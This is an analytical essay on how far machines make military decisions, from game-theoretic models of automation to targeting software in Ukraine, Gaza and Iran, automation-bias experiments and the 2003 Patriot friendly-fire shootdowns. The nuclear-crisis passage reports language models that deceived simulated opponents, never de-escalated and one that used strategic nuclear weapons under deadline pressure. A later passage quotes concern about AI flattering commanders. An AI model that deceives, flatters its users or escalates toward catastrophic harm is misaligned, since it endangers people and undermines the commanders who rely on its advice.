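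The result depends on the numbers, especially the assumption that automation works. Suppose instead that it is unreliable and that its mistakes, such as shooting down friendly aircraft, reduce the value of automating by c. Automating is then worth 4 − c against a rival that keeps humans in charge and 2 − c against one that automates, while keeping humans in charge is still worth 3 and 1 respectively. If c is greater than 1, keeping humans in charge is better in both cases, and neither state needs a treaty to stop it from automating.

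The cost of mistakes might also depend on what the rival does. A machine's error could start a war with a state that would otherwise have stayed at peace. If mistakes cost 2 for a state that automates alone but only 0.5 when both have automated, the table becomes:

| | B keeps humans in charge | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps humans in charge** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A automates** | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

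Each state now does best by matching the other. Mutual restraint and mutual automation are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, a state should automate only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

Real states play a different version of this game for each decision. A missile-defence system that fires by mistake over open sea may do little harm, while a mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the country that made it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The game predicts this when c is very large, although a public promise is limited evidence of what a state would do in a crisis.

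Restraint based on the machines' unreliability also lasts only until the machines improve. If engineers reduce c from 1.5 to 0.5 in the first version of the game, both states go back to automating, even though neither has become more aggressive. Preventing this would take an agreement, or a drawback to automation that better engineering does not remove.

### The battlefield singularity

Rivalry and speed can reinforce each other. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official whose work Payne (2026) cites in *AI Arms and Influence*, has warned of an arms race in speed. When one side's machines react faster, the other side has to speed up too, until the fighting moves too fast for people to deliberate. Neither side keeps its advantage for long, and both end up with less control and a higher risk of accidental escalation. Scharre compares this to automated share trading, though no referee can halt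 a war the way stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices collapse.

Some Chinese military writers call the end point of this process a battlefield "singularity". According to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), they expect AI to accelerate combat until the human mind cannot keep up. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and machines would do most of the fighting while people planned, administered and commanded. Because the idea concerns speed, it does not require machines with greater general intelligence than people.

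Much of Chinese strategists' interest in AI came from the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Kania reports that the Chinese military held high-level seminars about the match. Influential strategists took it as proof that AI could carry out the kind of analysis that commanders do in war. That conclusion went well beyond the evidence, because Go players see the whole board and follow fixed rules, while a commander often does not know where the enemy is or what the enemy wants.

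Kania thought that China might be less reluctant than the United States to take humans out of the loop, but she found no official Chinese strategy for military AI and expected opinions to differ. Chinese interest in military AI has continued. NDU Press (2025) counted 132 articles on the subject in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, in 2023; 40 pointed to uses in military decision-making and 27 to uses in unmanned weapons. But according to the South China Morning Post, Beijing has repeatedly said that AI should not replace human decision-making on the battlefield. The Post also reports a *PLA Daily* article that called AI's tendency to agree with its users a "severe threat" to command. Chinese military writers evidently worry about bad advice from machines as well as slow human decisions.

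The singularity is plausible for missile defence, cyberattacks and fights between swarms of drones, where deciding is the slow part, but much less plausible for a whole war. In DASH 3, a later experiment in the Air Force series, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce options and software took less than one (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). If the aircraft then need two hours to reach their targets, the software cuts the total from 139 minutes to about 121, or by 13%. This could matter against a target that is about to move, but most of the benefit doesn't require removing the commander, who could spend five minutes studying the options and still launch sooner than before.

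### Does better prediction make people less important?

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that greater military reliance on AI will make people more important in war. They draw on the economic idea that when bread becomes cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter. Similarly, machine learning makes it easier to predict, which here means filling in missing information, such as whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. They expect armed forces to make more predictions as a result, and so to need more judgment, meaning decisions about how good or bad each outcome would be.

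A small calculation shows the difference. Let p be the probability that an aircraft is hostile, B the benefit of shooting down a hostile one and H the harm of shooting down an innocent one. Firing is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H ÷ (B + H)

The officer should fire only when p is above 90% if the harm is nine times the benefit, or above 99% if it is 99 times the benefit. Software can estimate p, but somebody has to supply B and H, which change with the political situation. Shooting down a neutral country's aircraft during ceasefire talks could do far more harm than the same mistake a month earlier.

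In their 2020 essay for Brookings, Goldfarb and Lindsay used the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment to work out where machines would be useful:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

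They expect most military operations to involve poor data and difficult judgments, partly because a clever enemy will try to change any problem that a machine becomes good at solving.

Their argument still allows for a large handover. An officer who can fix B and H in advance makes one judgment that may cover thousands of shots. That judgment matters a great deal, but people then make a much smaller share of the individual decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that this can happen but think it is rare in war. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also limit the economic theory, treating prediction and judgment as complements only while judgment is not too difficult. They add that in complex environments much depends on whether better prediction makes automated decisions possible. In remarks published by Georgia Tech, Lindsay has asked when people will automate judgment and whether some parts of it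 can never be automated.

Recent results raise some doubt about the table's treatment of planning. In DASH-3, 48% of the options that people produced were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best software. These figures compare the best program with typical human performance, in a simulation where people had to add the effects of weather by hand. The software had done less well in DASH-2. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some of the machines' plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Air University describes the software's accuracy in that experiment as on par with people's. Both accounts could be right if the human plans were also often flawed.

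General-purpose language models have a more mixed record. Military Strategy Magazine reports that they were unreliable at calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory in trials at the US Army War College. This matters less for a system that can pass calculations and maps to ordinary software. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder skill, which is working out what the problem is before anyone proposes a plan. It gave models packets of ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents about invented crises, and checked their briefs against requirements written by planning experts. One requirement was to notice the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a possible change of regime later.

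The models met 58% of the requirements when a single document contained the answer, 49% when they had to combine several facts and 33% when they had to infer a planning judgment. This drop fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that judgment is the hard part. The best model got 62% of all items right. Most failures were omissions, which a busy commander may find harder to spot than a false statement. But Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human staff write briefs for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would do better. The four planners who graded a sample of the briefs also agreed only moderately about which requirements each brief met.

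Deciding how much a war aim is worth, or how much risk to accept for it, is a separate task, and studies of simulated nuclear crises come closer to testing it. Jensen and colleagues asked eight models each question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Some inconsistency was inevitable because the researchers used a setting that makes answers partly random, and people are inconsistent too. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models, so a government's choice of supplier could affect the advice it receives.

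Payne had three models play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned with some skill about what their opponents believed and would do next, and tried to deceive them. But none of them ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. One was passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat. Both nuclear studies used older models than *MA-Bench*, and behavior in a simulated crisis may not predict behavior in a real one. Still, the studies suggest that a model can predict well and have unstable or dangerous priorities. Goldfarb and Lindsay may have underestimated how much planning people could hand to machines, but their case for leaving decisions about escalation to people remains strong.

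## What machines decide in armed forces in 2026

In a typical attack, armed forces detect a possible target, identify it, nominate it for attack, plan the strike, approve it, carry it out and assess the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, though each armed force divides it a little differently. By late 2026, software does some of the work at every step. People still approve most of the attacks that are well documented publicly. The main exceptions involve missile defences and some of the newest drones.

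### Finding and identifying targets

Ukraine's military uses a program called Avengers to find tanks, artillery and other equipment in its drone video. The program processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*. That is about twice the figure a deputy minister gave in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The ministry also says that Avengers identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time.

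The ministry does not give the rate of false alarms, which matters just as much. Suppose a day's video shows 100 military vehicles and 10,000 other objects of similar size, such as tractors and burnt-out cars. Avengers would find 70 of the vehicles. If it wrongly marked 1% of the other objects, it would add 100 false alarms, and only 41% of the marked objects would be real targets. If it wrongly marked only 0.1% of them, the share would be 88%. An analyst could reasonably trust the program much more in the second case, though it finds 70% of the vehicles in both.

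The US military began Project Maven in 2017 to do similar work on video that its analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each potential target and analysts check the labels. In 2024, one US command was feeding the system data from 179 sources.

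An early case shows how much a machine's detection can matter even when a person decides whether to attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the public learned of Maven's part only years later.

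Software also helps to identify people. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes a fictional attack based on technology already in use. An analyst has to rely on a machine translation of a text message because nobody on duty reads the dialect. Another program uses phone records, social media contacts and camera sightings to score how likely the sender is to be a fighter. The analyst can reject the score, but software has selected or translated almost all the evidence the analyst could use to do so.

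### Nominating targets in Gaza

The best-known systems that recommend targets are Israel's Gospel, for buildings and other structures, and Lavender, for people. Gospel passes each recommendation to a human analyst, who decides whether to send it on. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war.

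Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024, based on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program that gave most of Gaza's residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers chose the score above which a person counted as a suspect, so they could lengthen the list by lowering the threshold.

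According to the investigation, the military checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The officers said they often approved a name within seconds, and that commanders routinely accepted the deaths of 5 to 20 civilians for each suspected militant. Israeli forces often bombed the suspects at home with their families.

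The Israeli military denies much of this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that military personnel assess every strike to limit harm to civilians. In both accounts, software sorts intelligence about people, and humans approve the attacks. The accounts differ on whether the humans did much independent checking, and no outsider has been able to examine the program or its records. The figures of 37,000 and 90% therefore rest on testimony from people in a position to know, which is weaker evidence than a published log.

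### Planning and approving strikes in Iran

Maven covers more of the steps from finding a target to striking it than Gospel or Lavender. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target the software has detected, and the software shows which aircraft or other weapons could reach it, ranked by factors such as flying time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

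The largest test so far was Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Stanley told a conference that they struck 13,000 in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 in September.

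CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with the war in Iraq, where coalition forces flew about 1,700 sorties on the opening day of the main air campaign in March 2003, including about 500 by cruise missiles. Sorties are not the same as targets, but armed forces could clearly deliver a huge opening attack without AI, because they spend months or years preparing the target list. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. That later pace is better evidence of Maven's usefulness, because planners probably depended on new targets by then.

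Savings in staff may be just as important. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as the model for automating other kinds of staff work. Exercises are easier than war because the headquarters isn't under fire or being fed false signals, but even a much smaller saving would let a force prepare more strikes.

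American commanders insist that people still approve the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the AI systems his forces were using. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* quotes a similar distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. In public demonstrations of Maven, a user has to order each attack, which fits these statements.

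On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Al-Monitor, the building had once been part of a military complex. An out-of-date record could lead to such a strike with or without AI, and officials have not publicly established whether software proposed the school as a target.

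### Carrying out strikes

Missile defences such as Phalanx and Aegis remain the clearest case of machines that fire without a person approving each shot. Navies automated them because incoming missiles left crews little time to react, and that is still true. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have been about five seconds from the ship.

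Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, so it does not measure autonomy.

The most common form of drone self-guidance takes over only at the end of the flight. A pilot finds a vehicle on the drone's video and marks it. Jamming often cuts the radio link as the drone comes down near the enemy, so software keeps the marked vehicle in the centre of the picture and steers towards it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The software controls the flight during that time, after the pilot has chosen the target. Ukraine's defence AI chief said in an interview carried by NDTV that the purpose of such automation is to decide faster than the enemy.

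Other drones choose the target too. Someone specifies the kinds of objects the drone should attack and sends it to an area, and the software decides which object to hit. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed attack drone with a camera and an AI module to June 2025. That October, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that identifies and selects targets independently. Russia presented another model, the Geran-4, in 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that some Russian systems run on a hobbyist's computer or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

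Sources disagree about whether fully autonomous drones exist. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on more than a dozen interviews and concluded that no single weapon could yet navigate, detect, select and strike autonomously. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise called full autonomy an aspiration. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A drone that picks one truck out of several, in an area that a planner has chosen, is an autonomous weapon even if it cannot find its own way across a country. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

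Ukraine wants the same ability for drones that intercept Shaheds. A deputy defence minister said in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that engineers had "partly implemented it in some devices". Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company develops autonomy for drones, predicted there could be thousands of such systems by the end of 2026. He has products to sell, so the minister's cautious statement is a better guide to what was working at the time.

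In early December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv in daylight with jet-powered drones, and Ukrainian officials said that some used AI to find targets. The Financial Times, in a report summarised by the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelenskyy, on what happens when jamming throws one of these drones off course. He said that under its standard program the drone keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while under another it strikes wherever it is. He also said that electronic warfare could neither bring the drones down nor redirect them (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*).

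On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a Kyiv shopping centre and killed at least four people. Nobody has shown publicly whether its software chose the building. Most of the evidence about these drones comes from Ukrainian officials and analysts, who can examine wreckage but have an interest in stressing how indiscriminate the attacks are. If their account is correct, Russian engineers decided in advance that hitting an unknown building was better than hitting nothing, and no person chose this particular building.

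Less information is public about the final step, assessing the damage. Defense One lists damage assessment among Maven's components, and users can watch drone or satellite images of a strike. The analyst Ivan Luzghin infers from the pattern of attacks that Russia uses videos posted by Kyiv's residents to see where its drones landed and adjust their guidance. Damage assessment matters because it can lead to a second strike and its results can be used to train the next version of the software.

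The table summarises who does what at each step.

| Step | What software does | Where | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks vehicles, weapons and people in video and satellite images | Ukraine, United States, Russia | Direct the sensors and check the marks |
| Identify | Matches objects to known types; scores people as suspected fighters | Ukraine, United States; Israel, on anonymous testimony | Confirm or reject, and set the threshold |
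| Nominate | Recommends buildings, vehicles and people for attack | Israel, United States | Decide which recommendations go forward |
| Plan | Ranks available weapons and aircraft | United States | Choose among the options |
| Approve | Fires within preset rules in missile defence; selects targets in some drones | Many navies; Russia, on Ukrainian accounts | Approve most other attacks |
| Strike | Fires interceptors and steers drones in the last stretch | Many navies; Ukraine, Russia | Fly most of the route, or launch and watch |
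| Assess | Collects images of the result | United States | Judge the damage and decide whether to strike again |

### Advice, execution and aims

A table like this could reflect three trends: machines making more recommendations, carrying out more actions or choosing more of the aims. The evidence that they are making more recommendations is strong. The number of Maven's users doubled within nine months, NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, and Ukraine's software examines twice as much video as it did that year. These figures come from governments that want to look modern, but independent reporting on the wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran supports the same conclusion.

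There is also good evidence that machines carry out more actions than they did in 2020, mainly in drones. Drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target have gone from experiment to regular use on both sides in Ukraine. It is unclear how widespread these drones are, because neither side publishes the share of strikes in which software steered the drone, or the share in which it picked the target.

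No public evidence shows an armed force letting a machine set its aims, meaning whom to fight, what to achieve or how much harm to accept. Lavender is the hardest case to classify, because a program that scores people as fighters helps decide who the enemy is. But according to the officers, people chose the threshold and the number of civilian deaths they would accept. The program then applied their policy to tens of thousands of people whom no officer had considered individually. People thus handed a large number of particular decisions to the program, under aims they had set.

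Advice from software can still influence commanders' aims. If software finds bridges more easily than command posts, commanders may bomb more bridges even though no one decided that bridges matter more. Armed forces do not release the records needed to test for this, which would show what the software proposed, what it left out and what commanders rejected. The Carnegie Endowment noted in its introduction to an interview about Maven that the public does not know which military decisions the United States is automating in Iran.

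Governments tend to release information that makes the technology look good. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance while the war was under way, yet six months later Stanley credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets and called the result "magic on the battlefield". That count does not show how many of the targets were the right ones. CSIS, which relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, writes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rates from combat.

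Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians or made targeting more accurate, and reported that civilian deaths rose after it was introduced. A companion analysis, *Maven's dawn*, reached a similar conclusion about early American use of AI in Somalia. AI may not have caused the rise in deaths, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. But given that rise, those who say that AI made the strikes more precise need to provide evidence.

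Because of secrecy, public accounts could understate or overstate how much machines decide. Armed forces may be using more autonomy than they admit, and Maven's long-concealed part in the 2019 raid suggests they have done so before. Makers and officials may also be calling ordinary software AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that misunderstanding about AI's part in the Iran strikes has obscured the more important issue of how much deliberation armed forces are giving up for speed.

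### Command above the tactical level

Above the tactical level, which concerns a single fight or target, staffs decide which units go where, what supplies they need and which operations come first. Much of this work is reading, calculation and paperwork, which in some ways suits software better than combat does. According to Army Technology, the British Army says AI has cut the time needed for a battlefield analysis for a corps, a formation of several divisions, from 72 hours to 60 minutes. Hunder reports in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that AI already helps to plan combat operations in Ukraine.

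US air campaigns still run on a planning cycle that takes 72 hours to turn a commander's priorities into a day's list of flights. CSET argues that decision-support systems could let planners revisit that timetable, and that similar tools could speed up the supply of ammunition to artillery units. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which is in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. Such bureaucratic habits have probably slowed the handover more than principles about human control have.

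Language models allow the Pentagon's Maven software to do work closer to that of a staff officer. Users can ask it questions in ordinary English, have it analyse documents and build assistants for particular tasks. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite images, has said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An unnamed official at the same agency claimed that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, those gains would cut a 50-hour process to one hour, but no published measurements support the claim.

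The models come from companies that also serve the public. Anthropic's Claude was the first to run in Maven on classified networks, and according to news reports it was used in the Iran war and in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute over limits on its use. Court filings in June revealed that Maven had also used a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in Iran. According to Stanley, the system supported strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. None of this shows whether a model suggested a target that people would not otherwise have attacked, or only summarised documents about targets they had already chosen.

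Official policy is to go much further. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, ordered it to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The Department of War (2026) memo sets up seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The department also wants the newest commercial models in its systems within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them.

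The memo gives officials strong reasons to hand work over to AI. Hegseth ordered his staff to rank AI projects by speed and impact, and to base future funding mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI may have their budgets reviewed. A new board can waive requirements not set in law. Hegseth also told the department to treat moving too slowly as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", by which he appears to mean AI that does not reliably do what its users intend.

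The memo does not authorise any agent to approve an attack, and its phrase about kill chain execution could cover anything from filling in forms to choosing a weapon. It shows what the Pentagon's leaders want and how they plan to reward it. The public record does not show whether staffs have since let agents make decisions that officers used to make. In the published examples from Maven, a person still makes the final choice between options.

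### Starting or widening a war

No state has announced that a machine may decide to start a war, and there is no well-documented case of a state secretly allowing this. The closest known arrangement is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. The leaders would switch it on in a crisis, and the system would then monitor for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with headquarters. In most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to order the launch.

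A machine could still help to start or widen a war without having authority to do so. An automatic air defence might shoot down a neutral country's aircraft, for example, or an AI system might give people bad advice. CNN reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that an intelligence report written partly with AI had wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying materials for Iran's nuclear weapons programme. US forces planned to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air when further checks revealed the mistake. People made every decision in that operation, but the error still came close to causing a confrontation with China.

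## How a person can keep the title and lose the decision

The US plan to intercept a Chinese ship went no further because someone checked the intelligence report in time. People who approve a machine's recommendations have the right to make such checks, but they can gradually stop checking even if no one takes that right away.

### How review turns into confirmation

Suppose an intelligence officer has to approve or reject targets that software proposes. At first she is sceptical and checks the drone video and intercepted messages behind each proposal. Even then, the software has already shaped her decision. It has searched thousands of hours of material and shown her only a few minutes of it, so she can't weigh the rest. It has also ranked the targets, so she tends to compare them with one another instead of asking whether any is worth attacking. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US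 National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that such filtering and ranking partly determine a decision before a person begins to make it.

The software also sends her new proposals faster than she can investigate them. Her commander can see how many are waiting but not how well she reviews them.

A person who reviews targets proposed by software can learn from experience to check them less. Most of the proposals she investigates turn out to be sound, so the time seems wasted. If she rejects a real rocket crew, she has to explain why she overruled the software. If she approves a bad target, she may never find out, because the system that proposed it also supplies the pictures of the result. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, wrote for the Modern War Institute that the person working with an AI system rarely has the expertise to audit it, and that inexperienced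 leaders may defer to it more than veterans do.

After some months, the officer opens the video only when something looks odd, and later she rarely opens it. She still approves every target, and nobody has changed the rules.

### What a thorough check costs

Suppose that the software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and that reviewers never reject a good one. Suppose they catch 20% of the errors if they spend 20 seconds on each recommendation and 80% if they spend 30 minutes. With these invented catch rates, they would approve eight wrong recommendations at the faster pace and two at the slower one.

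| | 20 seconds each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 33 minutes | 50 hours |
| Errors caught | 2 | 8 |
| Errors approved | 8 | 2 |
| Share of approved recommendations that are wrong | 8.2% | 2.2% |

The quick review is hardly better than approving everything, which would leave 10% wrong. The thorough review catches six more errors but takes about eight extra hours for each. Six reviewers could finish the thorough review in a long working day, so a commander can regain control by adding staff, but many armed forces adopt such software to reduce staff. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of such brief reviews were probably wrong.

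Better software makes thorough review harder to justify. If only one recommendation in 100 is wrong, thorough reviewers work more than 60 hours for each error they catch, ten times as long as before. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

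But better software with quick review would let through only 0.8 errors per 100 recommendations, fewer than the two that get through when people carefully check the worse software. People can therefore lose effective control while results improve, which makes objections less likely. The danger is in unusual cases, where the software's good record is a poor guide, and in volume. If the better software makes 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, quick reviewers again approve eight errors.

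### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft with some of its features hidden belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

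Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a modest background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The fall at the top of the curve is uncertain because few participants knew much about AI; only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

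In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were at most 25 years old and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When the researchers looked only at trials where the advice was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

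The cadets also paid more attention to evidence of reliability. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate either way.

Kahn and colleagues found even more distrust than misplaced trust. They report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of those rounds, would produce about 520 trials with advice of any kind. The researchers counted 516.

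Distrust of a machine had much worse consequences in a real case. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as an airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A human veto would not have helped, because the humans made the mistake.

The cadet study can't show that military training caused the better results. Cadets were better at identifying aircraft before they received any advice, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The typical cadet also finished in 12 minutes, which is too short for habits to form or attention to fade. Perhaps most importantly, all participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst whose screen already shows a box around the target doesn't start with an independent opinion.

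### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, although they had the authority to stop the missiles. An operator has to authorise each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, the system's maker, has described this as automated operation with a "man-in-the-loop" override.

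The fullest account is *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. Engineers took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, which are more crowded and ambiguous, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But crews could not engage ballistic missiles manually in the time available, so in 1991 they used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system. Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. The Army then cut operators' training and assigned less experienced crews to operate the system.

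In late March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of Patriot, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down until it understood the cause. Commanders instead left Patriot in automatic mode, but they wanted a second look before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby and none could fire until someone made it ready.

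In early April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was coordinating several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the non-existent missile, but its seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died. The director had not realised that, in automatic mode, the order to prepare was also the decision to fire.

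An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In a third incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar because the pilot's side mistook the battery for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon.

American Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. A typical crew could serve through the whole war without seeing the system make a fatal mistake. Such rare errors still mattered because Iraq fired only nine missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

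Besides misplaced trust, the Defense Science Board also blamed the electronic system for telling friend from foe, which had performed badly in exercises, and poor communications, which left batteries isolated. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing listed jammed communications and "atrophied" air-defence skills. Automation also had benefits. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

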